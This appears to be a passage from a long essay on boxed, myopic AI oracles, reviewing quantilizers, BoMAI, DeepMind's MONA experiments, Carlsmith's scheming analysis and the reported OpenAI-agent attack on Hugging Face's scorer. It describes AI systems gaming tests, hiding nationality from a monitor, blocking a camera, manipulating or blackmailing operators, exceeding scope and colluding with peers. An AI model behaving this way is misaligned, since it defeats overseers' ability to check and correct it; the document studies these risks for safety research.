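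A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, meaning a source of options whose risk people already accept, such as the repair plans that the water company's engineers would write. It ranks those plans by its own goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it picks from the best-scoring hundredth. It can never choose a plan more than 1/q times as often as the engineers would. If D(a) is the probability that the engineers write plan a, and h(a) is the harm it does, then

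expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm from the engineers' own plans. Suppose one in a million of those plans is disastrous. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans are in the top hundredth, and the quantilizer picks one with a probability of one in 10,000. This bound holds however wrong the system's goal is, even if the goal is hostile. A maximiser choosing from the same plans has no such bound, because it would pick a disastrous plan whenever one ranked first.

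The guarantee weakens with use. After 100 answers, the total risk is at most 1%. After 10,000, the limit is 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. If each answer carried the full risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster by then would be about 63%. A company that asked ten questions a day would reach 10,000 answers in less than three years. If two answers were harmful only in combination, the factor of 100 would apply to each, and the pair could be 10,000 times as likely as if the engineers had written both.

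The company also has to know the original risk. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is disastrous, it would have to examine about three million plans and find no disastrous ones. A random choice also inherits any flaw that is common in the engineers' plans, such as Gwern's insecure database. Quantilizers are therefore most useful where people have long experience with a task and need only a moderate improvement on what they already do.

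### Correcting errors before they add up

The other way to use a system with a flawed goal is to keep the stakes of each answer low. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In *Low stakes alignment*, he considers a system that makes T decisions one after another. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter if all later ones are good, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on the results. His target is for the total loss, compared with a properly aligned system, to grow no faster than

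ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision then shrinks as the system is used. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, ignoring a constant factor, the total loss is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and 10,000 after a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. The target is useful only if ρk, the damage that can occur before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. In practice k can be large, since about three months passed before anyone noticed the first of Anthropic's breaches in 2026.

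Standard mathematics guarantees this kind of result for simple learning problems. Christiano has no proof for neural networks, but he thinks it reasonable to expect something similar. He also assumes that the systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people. A working box would help justify that assumption.

His argument assumes the objective is correct. He proposed the low-stakes setting to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making a system pursue it reliably, and retraining helps with only the second. If the water company retrains its oracle every week on the number of burst mains, moving a crew to repairs will look right each time, and after five weeks nobody will be testing the water. Christiano warned that a situation can deteriorate this way, "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. A reader of his post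 later argued that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, but cited no measurements.

In the crews example, somebody has to check what the goal leaves out, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how that could work. In a revised version of their model, the person regularly replaces the machine's goal with one that counts whichever attributes currently matter most. After the oracle has moved one crew to the mains, an additional crew is worth more in testing than in repairs. The company would then switch the goal to testing, and the oracle would recommend moving the crew back.

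They prove that each step improves the outcome if the machine changes the world slowly enough between corrections. The proof assumes that the machine does not waste resources, so it lowers one attribute only to raise another. Without that assumption, the person's safest choice is to switch the machine off at once. The person must also judge correctly which attributes matter most, and the machine must not interfere when the person changes its goal.

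### When limited power is enough

The limited-power argument holds for questions where the company could act on any permitted answer, even the worst, without crossing an irreversible threshold. If the company can't be sure of this, it has to rely on a weak search and a known base rate, and stop before the risks of many answers add up. In both cases, someone must measure what the oracle's goal ignores, early enough to reverse a run of small losses.

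The company can meet these conditions more easily for some questions than for others. Moving a crew for a week is easy to undo if the company knows how many crews the tests need. Draining a reservoir in a dry summer is hard to undo, even though the oracle could recommend it in a single word from an approved list. *An AI-in-a-box success model* similarly advises operators to ask technical questions whose answers they can check quickly and to avoid irreversible steps. It relies on a competent team to follow that advice. The team would have to keep doing so as the oracle built up a good record and people became more willing to let it decide larger matters.

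## An oracle that cares only about the current question

An oracle that cares about later questions has a reason to build trust. It could answer small questions well for years, then use that trust to give one bad answer about something large. A myopic oracle, which cares only about the current question, gains nothing from this plan.

Myopia alone doesn't make a system safe, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for the sake of their current task. A box alone is also weak, because a patient system can wait for its answers to change things outside. Designers therefore usually combine the two.

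### The door that ends the episode

The most detailed design of this kind is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2019. The system shares a sealed room with an operator, who types in replies and rewards. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter extended the analysis in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

The safety of the design depends mainly on the door. When the operator presses the button to leave, the computer ends the episode and gives the system a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. To keep information in, Cohen and colleagues place the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each pair of walls and a metal cage around the outside. They think a large company could afford to build it.

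Suppose BoMAI considers a plan to take over the water company's computers. It chooses its outputs only to raise the reward for the current episode. It cannot affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then every reward in the episode is final. Control of the computers would therefore come too late to raise its reward. The same is true of money, hardware or influence over people outside the room, which would help with almost any goal if they arrived in time. Cohen and colleagues call a system "unambitious" if it has no reason to shape the outside world.

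The short horizon is part of the system's objective. At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, BoMAI maximises

V = E[ r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1) | everything that has happened so far ]

Here r_j is the reward at step j, and E is the expected value according to the system's model of the world. At step 15 of a 20-step episode, only five rewards are left to count. Since no reward exceeds 1, no plan can be worth more than 5 to the system, however much power it would bring later.

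### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI has to learn which outputs earn reward, and a system that learned by trying everything might try something dangerous. Cohen and colleagues leave the experiments to a human mentor, who is not the operator. In some episodes the mentor chooses every output while the system observes. Before each episode, the system estimates how much it would learn from this about the world and about the mentor's way of working. If IG is that expected gain in information, the mentor takes over with probability

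p = min(1, η × IG)

where η is a positive constant. In all other episodes, the system takes the model of the world it considers most probable and follows whichever plan has the highest expected reward under that model.

The limited-exploration theorem shows that the probability of the mentor taking over in an episode shrinks towards zero. This follows because the squares of these probabilities, summed over infinitely many episodes, have a finite expected total. The proof relies on the system starting with a finite amount of uncertainty, which it expects to reduce whenever the mentor takes over.

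The theorem does not guarantee that the mentor can ever stop. If the probability of a call in episode i were 1/i, the squares of the probabilities would add up to only about 1.64, but the mentor should expect about 10 calls in the first 10,000 episodes and about 14 in the first million. The calls would never stop, though they would be very little work for one person.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because they doubt that any person learns everything they could from their observations. That expectation is speculative, and the reward is still only what the operator chooses to type.

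### What the system has to believe

The argument about the door describes how the actual room works. The room's design protects people only if the system's model of the world matches this, and the system has to learn that model from experience.

Cohen and colleagues describe how this could fail. When the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in a memory cell. One model of the world predicts the number the operator types, and another predicts the number the cell ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models have made the same predictions in every past episode, so the data cannot show which is right. A system using the second model might trick the operator, once he had left, into starting a process that would change the cell, and the reward would then no longer be final when the door opened.

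Since experience can't settle the matter, Cohen and colleagues rely on the prior, the weight the system gives each model before seeing any data. They treat each model as a simple computer with two working memories. The first has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and the second is unlimited, but the model can search it only between episodes.

A model must produce its predicted rewards during the episode. If those rewards depend on what the episode's outputs later cause outside, the model has to work out the outside events in its limited memory. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave that work until afterwards, when it has unlimited memory. Penalising the use of limited memory therefore favours models in which nothing outside can affect the current reward. The weight of a model is proportional to

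(1 / (S² N_S)) × β^Space, where Space = ℓ + log₂ S

S is the number of internal states in the model's program, N_S is the number of programs with that many states, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If two models have the same number of states but one needs ten more memory cells, that model starts with 1,024 times less weight than the other when β = 0.5, and ten billion times less when β = 0.1.

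The safety theorem uses two definitions. A model is benign if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on any outside event that the episode's outputs cause. A model is ε-accurate from episode i if its probabilities for everything that happens from then on, given how the system behaves, differ from the true ones by at most ε.

The theorem rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. For sufficiently small ε, it holds with probability 1 that, for every episode i, any model that is ε-accurate from episode i but not benign uses more space than μ, the perfectly accurate model. Given this assumption, they prove that

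lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the system's chosen model is always benign) = 1

The proof is short. With enough experience, the chosen model becomes ε-accurate. If β is small enough, it also very probably ends up using no more space than μ. By the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would use more space than μ, so the chosen model must be benign.

Reducing β penalizes memory more harshly, which makes the system safer but could also require much more of the mentor's time. The bound in the limited-exploration theorem is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true model. If that model needs a lot of memory, reducing β lowers its weight and raises the bound.

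### Evidence for the assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that a larger environment takes more memory to model. They used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that had scored above the median. They measured each task's size by how many numbers describe its state, and the network's memory by the width of its widest hidden layer.

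Tasks with more numbers describing their state generally had wider networks. The network was 24 units wide for the pole-balancing task, which has 4 state numbers, and 400 units wide for a two-legged walking task, which has 24. But a harder version of the walking task needed 1,600 units with the same 24 state numbers, and a pendulum task with 3 state numbers needed fewer units than a car task with 2.

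Cohen and colleagues present this as a sign that the assumption is testable and do not claim to have settled it. The test is quite indirect. The leaderboard entrants were trying to score well, not to save memory, and their networks chose actions rather than modelling the world. The assumption also allows no exceptions among accurate models, so a general upward trend is much weaker than what the theorem needs. A more direct test would add an outside world to an existing task and measure whether modelling both takes more memory.

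Even if the assumption is true, nobody can run BoMAI. The theorems hold only if BoMAI's models include the true world, so it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer BoMAI as a theoretical design whose safety features developers might copy into a practical system.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit. The theorem does not identify the episode after which the system is safe, and the operators could not recognise that episode when it came. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the danger before then is small, because the mentor's episodes would quickly teach the system that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for a system that starts out knowing nothing, but a current language model would start out knowing a great deal about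 the world, so it could make such plans before it had learned anything about the door.

### Myopic training in real models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied myopic training to models that developers can actually run. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score for behaviour its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early step prepares for a later one and neither is enough alone.

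Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, teaches a system to choose the step i that maximises all the rewards still to come:

r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It replaces that sum with

r_i + A_i

where A_i is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step leads to. The system can therefore learn steps that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has an incentive to control its current reward but none to control later ones.

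Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback. In a coding task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its training scores were high, but it did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The MONA-trained model had lower training scores but did better on the proper tests.

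In a loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, summarising the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality hardly affected its decisions.

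The third task was a small grid puzzle called Camera Dropbox. The system is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera then detects the box and ends the game. But the system can also block the camera with one box and score with both. Systems that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the fully myopic one did not.

MONA limits performance because the system cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant, and MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert could do from each position, an ideally trained MONA system does at least as well as that expert. They nevertheless advised against using MONA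 on the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 18 months later, which makes that advice look dated, although nobody has tested whether myopic training would have prevented the attack.

The benefit also disappears if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and the quality of the copy's decision determined the approval for the first step. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. A water company would have the same problem if it tested each piece of its oracle's advice before grading it, because the oracle would again earn reward for what its advice caused.

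The approval in these experiments came from fixed rules, a language model or, in the puzzle, a policy known to be good. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried approval that a simple program had learned from examples. Farquhar and colleagues' released data for a neural-network version of the puzzle show hacking in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Heath's best system with learned approval did not hack either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with accurate approval.

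This result is hard to interpret because Heath trained that system for 1,536 steps, while the original work used about a million, and most of his results come from single runs. As he points out, a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His work also does not establish whether a realistic overseer would be good enough, which matters because no real oracle will have a perfect one.

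### Manipulating the operator

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear. An oracle that gives one answer per episode takes only one step, so MONA doesn't make its current answer honest. MONA is still evidence that short-term training can stop a system from preparing for later episodes.

BoMAI has the same gap because it earns reward for convincing the operator, so the truth of an answer affects its reward only as far as the operator can recognise it. Current models are more persuasive than skilled people, and a stronger system might find it easier to convince the operator than to solve a hard problem.

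Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might deceive the operator but do not consider this dangerous, because if the system has no aims outside the room, people can discover the deception, change the set-up and try again. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, the team, now better informed, can ask for a new one. In the next episode, it can ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail, so it should become harder to fool with each round.

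The reply works for deliberate plans, but manipulation can also do harm that nobody planned. If the operator leaves the room convinced of a false theory of water treatment, the company may poison its customers, even though the system gains nothing from that. Unplanned harm is less likely to be catastrophic than harm a capable system is working towards. Still, the system would be choosing its words to produce a strong conviction, and each new attempt could produce a conviction with terrible side effects.

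Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it the maximum reward, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. A frightened operator would have to work out what counts as doing nothing, but he could also end the episode at once.

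The rule about the door creates a smaller problem, because it can reward the system for hiding an emergency. Suppose the operator asks whether the main under a hospital is about to burst, and the true answer is yes. If the system tells him so, he will leave, and it will get 0 for all the remaining steps. It would earn more by telling him that the main is fine. Operators could avoid this by giving a single reward that ends the episode, so that the system gains nothing by keeping anyone in the room.

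Cohen and colleagues suggest two variants to make answers more truthful. In one, two systems in the room argue opposite sides of a yes/no question, and both lose if the door opens early. This helps if a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. In the other, the operator states a probability c that an event will happen, and the system scores log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it does not. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens scores −0.11, while a forecast of 0.5 scores −0.69. The system therefore does best by telling the operator things that improve his forecasts. The system would still need to be boxed, because outside the box it might replace the operator with something better at forecasting.

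### Discount rates and chains of short-term goals

A developer could also shorten a system's horizon with a high discount rate, which makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. But later rewards never lose all their value. Even if a reward's value halves with each day of delay, all future days together can be worth as much as today. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a fixed horizon, which gives full weight to rewards within it and none to rewards beyond it.

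A horizon that moves forward with the system has another weakness. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noted in *Thinking inside the box* that short-term goals can form a chain that works like a long-term one. For example, a water company's oracle that cares about today and tomorrow might recommend a live data feed on Monday because it will improve Tuesday's forecast. On Tuesday it might use the feed to argue for remote readings from the valves, which will help on Wednesday. By the end of the month it could be connected to the whole network without ever having planned more than a day ahead.

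Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar complication in MONA when the horizon is longer than one step. Rewards beyond the current horizon shape the system's later choices, and those choices affect rewards within the current horizon. The researchers think this effect is hard to predict but probably milder than ordinary long-term planning.

BoMAI's episodes do not overlap, so even at the last step of one episode, the system gives no weight to the first step of the next. People could still link the episodes through their own actions. If the company installs a data feed because the advice was good, the next episode starts with the feed in place, whether or not the system aimed for that.

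### Resetting after each answer

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose help Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge in *Thinking inside the box*, proposed resetting an oracle after every answer. The operators would restore the same saved copy each time, so the system could not carry a plan from one question to the next unless something outside its memory had preserved the plan.

Even if the oracle is reset after each question, its operators' memories could carry its influence into the next one. An operator who comes to trust the oracle on Monday will still trust it on Tuesday. Records can also carry a plan forward, because operators who paste an old answer into a new question give the system a message from its earlier self. OpenAI's agents showed how useful such messages can be when they left notes for one another on a shared service. A reset also doesn't prevent harm from a single answer.

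A reset also leaves the system's goals unchanged, so every restored copy starts with the same ones. The copies might coordinate without exchanging messages, as any group of similar oracles might. A copy that cares about all the copies' rewards could still contribute to a long plan. Resetting therefore works best alongside myopia, as a backup in case the myopia is imperfect.

Erasing the system's memory after each answer also conflicts with the proof for BoMAI, which relies on the system keeping its full history and learning from it. Without that history, the system would always be in its first episode, which the theorem does not cover. The operators could instead let it learn for a long time, then freeze it and restore that copy after each question, but they could not know whether they had frozen it late enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

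### Whether myopic training produces a myopic system

BoMAI is myopic by construction, because its program explicitly calculates the plan with the highest reward for the episode. Developers can't read such a calculation in a neural network. They train the network with short-term rewards and hope it learns to optimize for nothing else.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid them. Language models, for example, are trained to predict one word at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. A model may also have acquired a character or a set of aims before the myopic training begins, and may then pursue a hack that the training never rewarded.

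A system can carry out a long-term hack by accident because the first step brings a high immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues also give an artificial example in which looking further ahead makes things worse: a system that considers one step earns a total of 91, while one that considers two steps earns −91. The length of a system's horizon is therefore an imperfect guide to its behavior over a longer period.

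They reply that stumbling on a harmful strategy is much less dangerous than searching for one. Long plans that look good to an overseer but turn out badly are hard to find, and a myopic system has no reason to look for them. Their experiments partly support this. The models did try multi-step hacks during training, but the myopic ones did not learn to use them. However, both language-model tasks lasted only two steps, and they had not set out to test a model that already had a long-term goal.

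The harder case is an oracle that already wants computing hardware when the water company begins to train it on short episodes. If it can keep that goal and still give excellent answers, it will earn the same rewards as a truly myopic oracle, so the training will not correct the goal. Short-term rewards discourage the hidden goal only when pursuing it makes the current answer worse.

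## Whether resource costs deter malicious plans

According to *An AI-in-a-box success model*, most malicious plans make the current answer worse because they use computation that could have gone into it. This is an opportunity cost, the reward a system gives up by using computation or time for something else. Suppose the water company gives its oracle one minute to rank the mains. If the oracle spends ten seconds looking for a way onto the network, it has fifty seconds left for the ranking and may get a lower mark.

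The cost deters the oracle only if it outweighs what the plan offers. A system that compares the two would try a plan only if

p × γᵗ × G > C + q × L

Here G is what the system gains if the plan works, in the same units as its reward, p is the chance that the plan works, and t is the number of steps before the gain arrives. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward's value for each step of delay. C is the reward the system forgoes by working on the plan, q is the chance that people catch it, and L is what it loses if they do.

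The post's claim is about C, but developers can also change the other terms. Isolation lowers p, monitoring raises q, and myopic training should lower γ.

### A small error in the horizon

In an invented example, an oracle earns a reward of 1 for a perfect answer and is certain that a malicious plan would earn it 1,000 after 100 steps. The forgone reward and expected penalty from pursuing the plan total 0.05.

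With a discount factor of 0.90 per step, the gain is worth 1,000 × 0.90¹⁰⁰, or about 0.03, and the oracle rejects the plan. With a factor of 0.95, the same gain is worth about 5.9, and the oracle accepts the plan. The decision changes at about 0.906, so developers who aimed for 0.90 but got 0.91 would have an oracle that accepts the plan. At 0.95, even a box that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would not deter the oracle, because a one-in-100 chance of success would still be worth 0.059.

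A system whose horizon ends with the episode would reject the plan at any cost above zero. But if the system gave later rewards more than 1/20,000 of their full weight, the plan would again be worth more than 0.05. Developers cannot measure a trained network's horizon that precisely.

The error has a large effect because the potential gain is large. If the oracle could gain at most 5, the plan would be worth only 0.03 at a discount factor of 0.95, and the oracle would reject it. A system with modest aims is therefore safer than an ambitious one with the same horizon.

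Opportunity cost deters a system only while more work on the answer would noticeably improve its reward. If the oracle finishes a good ranking in 20 seconds, working on it for the other 40 would add little, so the oracle can spend that time on something else while losing almost no reward. The company could cut the time limit to 20 seconds, but then the oracle would do worse on harder questions.

### Weak systems with little to lose

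Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a similar trade-off for "schemers", systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He estimated a chance of about 25% that using standard methods to train a goal-directed system somewhat above human level on long, varied, real-world tasks would produce a schemer.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why a weak system might not seek power, including that the attempt uses resources and may fail. Most people would benefit from a billion dollars, but few try to start a billion-dollar company. Bostrom had described a system that takes over galaxies to check repeatedly that it has made one paperclip. Carlsmith replies that this makes most sense for a system that faces no obstacles. The extra checks add very little, so a system that had to neglect its main task to make them possible would probably skip them.

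Whether a system has reason to scheme also depends on how long it is willing to wait. Carlsmith imagines ten-minute episodes and a system that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months. If it cannot escape for at least a year, it has no reason to scheme for one. He adds that rapid AI progress could make escape possible sooner, so six months might later be long enough.

These reasons favour the boxed oracle, which faces more barriers than most systems. But a system that can achieve little by behaving well also has little to lose by attempting a takeover. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of a system that wants as many paperclips as possible. It can make a dozen during training before people catch and modify it, or 10⁷⁰ if it ever takes over, so even a one-in-10⁶⁸ chance of takeover would be worth more to it than the dozen. A system that wants only one paperclip would not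 take that chance if it could make a dozen now. If it could make none during the episode, it could still have reason to attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

An oracle that wants computing hardware and gets none for ranking mains is in a similar position. If it ranks them less well, it loses marks that it does not value for themselves, so C is close to zero. It may still want good marks because the company might otherwise retrain it or switch it off, but then only the expected penalty deters it. A stricter box lowers its chance of success but does not increase what it would lose by trying.

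Good behaviour can also serve a bad goal while using almost no extra resources. Carlsmith compares a system with such a goal to a worker who enjoys making widgets, likes good reviews, and plans to give the wages to charity. All three motives lead the worker to do the same work. Opportunity costs may therefore discourage a patient oracle from sabotaging today's answer, but they give it little reason to abandon its long-term goal.

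### Whether training removes costly reasoning

The resources a malicious plan requires may make it less likely even if the system never considers them. Training strengthens whatever computation earns higher scores, so it might weed out systems that use some of their computation for scheming.

Carlsmith lists the extra work a schemer must do. It has to work out that scoring well will help it gain power later, and keep checking whether the time has come to escape. It may also sabotage its developers' safety work, which means hiding what it did and keeping its excuses consistent. He compares looking for an escape to deciding whether to commit a crime in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps. A schemer that waits too long gives people time to block its escape, but checking too often distracts it from its task and lowers its score.

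Carlsmith also roughly estimates how much computation a schemer's extra reasoning uses. Suppose a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them to decide to play along with its training. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the computation the network could have spent on earning reward. The usual counterargument is that training favours simple goals, and a schemer's goal can be simpler because almost any long-term goal will do. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save at most a millionth of the network's parameters, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. He therefore expects the extra computation to matter more than the saving in parameters.

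He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and it leaves out several ways a system could save effort. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its work on the task. A system with memory could decide once and reuse the conclusion. Resetting an oracle after each answer would erase a conclusion held in its working memory, but not one that training had built into the network. A loss of 0.1% might be too small to affect training when marks vary for many other reasons.

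Developers could make malicious planning harder by giving the system less time and computation, making it write its reasoning where people can read it, and setting traps that are harder to tell from real opportunities. Carlsmith notes that deception often succeeds among people despite the effort it takes, and that an adult can easily fool children in a game of bluffing. These measures should therefore work best on systems that are not much more capable than their overseers.

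### When the forbidden route is cheapest

Resource costs don't deter a malicious plan that is itself a way to get the reward, because the plan replaces the work of finding a good answer instead of competing with it for resources. Suppose the water company's oracle needs a minute to model the soil around each main but only a second to alter the program that grades its ranking. Altering the program saves it 59 seconds and gets it full marks. A short horizon doesn't deter this plan either, because the reward arrives within the episode.

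Limits on time and computation then have the opposite effect from the one Carlsmith wants. They make a schemer's extra reasoning harder, but they also make honest work harder to finish and a shortcut more attractive. *An AI-in-a-box success model* partly anticipates this by advising operators to make sure that the easiest way to produce a plan they like is to produce one that is likely to work. Meeting that condition is the main difficulty, because an oracle is most useful on questions where honest work is hard.

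*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on standard and harder versions of the same tasks. Both versions had the same shortcuts, but the median number of tool calls in a successful honest solution was 12 in the standard versions and 23 in the harder ones. Models that had almost never cheated on the standard versions cheated measurably more often on the harder ones. These models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard versions.

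In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), cheating fell steadily as it became harder to do. Five models played a word-guessing game on a computer that also held a file containing the solution. There were six levels of difficulty, from a plainly visible file to one that was encrypted and buried among many folders, and each model ran 30 times at each level. Two models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

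Models may have cheated less at the harder levels because the effort of searching deterred them, or because they failed to find the file. A more capable model would find more of the files, so any drop in cheating caused by failed searches would not last. The results support putting barriers around the scoring program, but they don't show that those barriers would deter a stronger system.

### The motive in the Hugging Face attack

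The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the cheapest-route objection. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were labeled as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels in detail, but if they are roughly right, most of the attackers were pursuing the reward for their assigned task, as the objection predicts.

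Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Honest work could not succeed, so they gave up nothing by spending time on cheating. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its scope but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

Some agents explicitly weighed their remaining resources. Other agents asked one of them to end its run early in an experiment that might reveal how the scorer worked. It hesitated because it had a very large budget left and might be giving up its own chance of success. But it had already seen its flag in a way it thought would disqualify it, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents recruiting for such experiments often looked for others with little budget left. The 2022 post suggests that this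 sort of calculation could deter malicious plans, but here it favoured the forbidden plan.

The attack used a lot of resources, occupying hundreds of agents, and it was unnecessary. The agents didn't recognize this because they held a false belief about the scorer. A system may choose a shortcut just because it looks better than honest work, and almost any shortcut looks better when honest work seems hopeless.

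The agents also acted for reasons other than their own reward. METR found a wish to help peers or the group in 21 of the 100 cases. One agent decided that its budget was large enough to do exploratory research for others, even though it was unsure whether this would improve its own score. An inequality that counts only a system's own reward would leave out this motive.

### Experiments with penalties

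Another study, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), varied the penalty for breaking a rule. Twelve models had to choose a printer toner supplier for a simulated company. A regulation required an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Some versions of the instructions mentioned a fine of $2,400, $4,800 or $7,200 and called an audit unlikely, possible or likely.

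A small penalty sometimes reduced compliance. When the instructions stated the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. It complied in 34% of trials with a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit, and in 100% with a $7,200 fine and a likely audit. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% under the small fine, but five of the twelve models stayed at 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but the drops for Gemini and Gemma are too large to dismiss.

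Okamoto and colleagues think that naming a fine leads a model to treat a prohibition as a price. The comparison would be simple, since a small fine that is unlikely to be imposed costs less, on average, than the certificate. But the model that had obeyed when no fine was named had not been making that comparison. For an oracle, a weak threat could therefore be worse than a plain rule if it leads the system to weigh the penalty against what it would gain by disobeying. The evidence is indirect, because the fine fell on the company and the model itself lost nothing.

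*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that models' choice between truthful and misleading reports of the factors behind an answer depended heavily on whether they saw the payoffs. When they saw the expected payoff of each report, they overwhelmingly hid factors under an audit rule that rewarded hiding them, and overwhelmingly told the truth when the chance of an audit did not depend on what they reported. When they saw only a description of the rule and had to work out the payoffs, they chose the truthful report much less often.

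The models responded strongly to penalties that the researchers stated and much less to penalties the models had to infer. This gives less reason to expect that an oracle will notice when a malicious plan is a poor use of computation. A more capable system might infer penalties more reliably, but it would also be better at recognizing which ones are too weak to matter.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, a goal it could keep only by taking a harmful action, and varied what it would lose by refusing. The model leaned further towards harm when the goal was more important and further towards refusal when the harm was more severe. The two effects were additive and together explained more than half of the variation in held-out cases.

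In simulated office tasks, the model took fewer harmful actions when it had to discover the conflict for itself. Jaipersaud and Creager found that this was mostly because many runs never reached a decision, not because the model refused. A laboratory that saw only the low rate of harm could wrongly conclude that the model was choosing to avoid harm, and the rate might rise with a better model that understood the situation.

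These experiments show that costs can change how often models break rules. But none of them let a system divide its own computation between the current answer and a plan to gain power later, so the trade-off in the 2022 post remains untested.

### Oracles that prefer their operators to a rival

The "reversely aligned" oracle in *An AI-in-a-box success model* has a different reason not to manipulate its operators. Manipulation could leave them weaker against the rival AI that the oracle wants to keep out of power, which gives it an incentive to offer useful advice. A myopic oracle has no stake in who wins, and according to the post, its long-term plans would probably be unreliable.

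The paper measures this preference on a scale where the oracle's own rule is worth 1 and the default outcome, in which neither it nor its operators prevail, is worth 0. Suppose that rule by the operators is worth 0.95 and that they will prevail if the oracle does nothing to undermine them. A successful manipulation would then gain the oracle only 0.05, while a failure that let the rival win would lose it 0.95. An attempt with a 1% chance of success would be worth making only if its chance of handing victory to the rival was below about one in 1,900.

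On the same numbers, the oracle would still manipulate people when it had little to lose. If operators merely discarded a suspicious answer and asked again, the oracle would lose nothing by failing, so any chance of gaining 0.05 would be worth taking. The post accepts this and calls for a carefully designed box. It also proposes asking this oracle only for high-level ideas, in very short answers, and having a myopic oracle criticise them at greater length.

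Such an oracle could be easier to build than one with human values, because it needs to care about only one limited thing, which it would get almost in full if humans won. The author admits having little idea what that thing could be. An unlimited goal would not work, since an oracle that wanted ever more paperclips would value its own rule far above anything its operators might allow. Rival systems trained in similar ways could also have similar goals, and the oracle might then prefer a rival's victory to its operators' victory.

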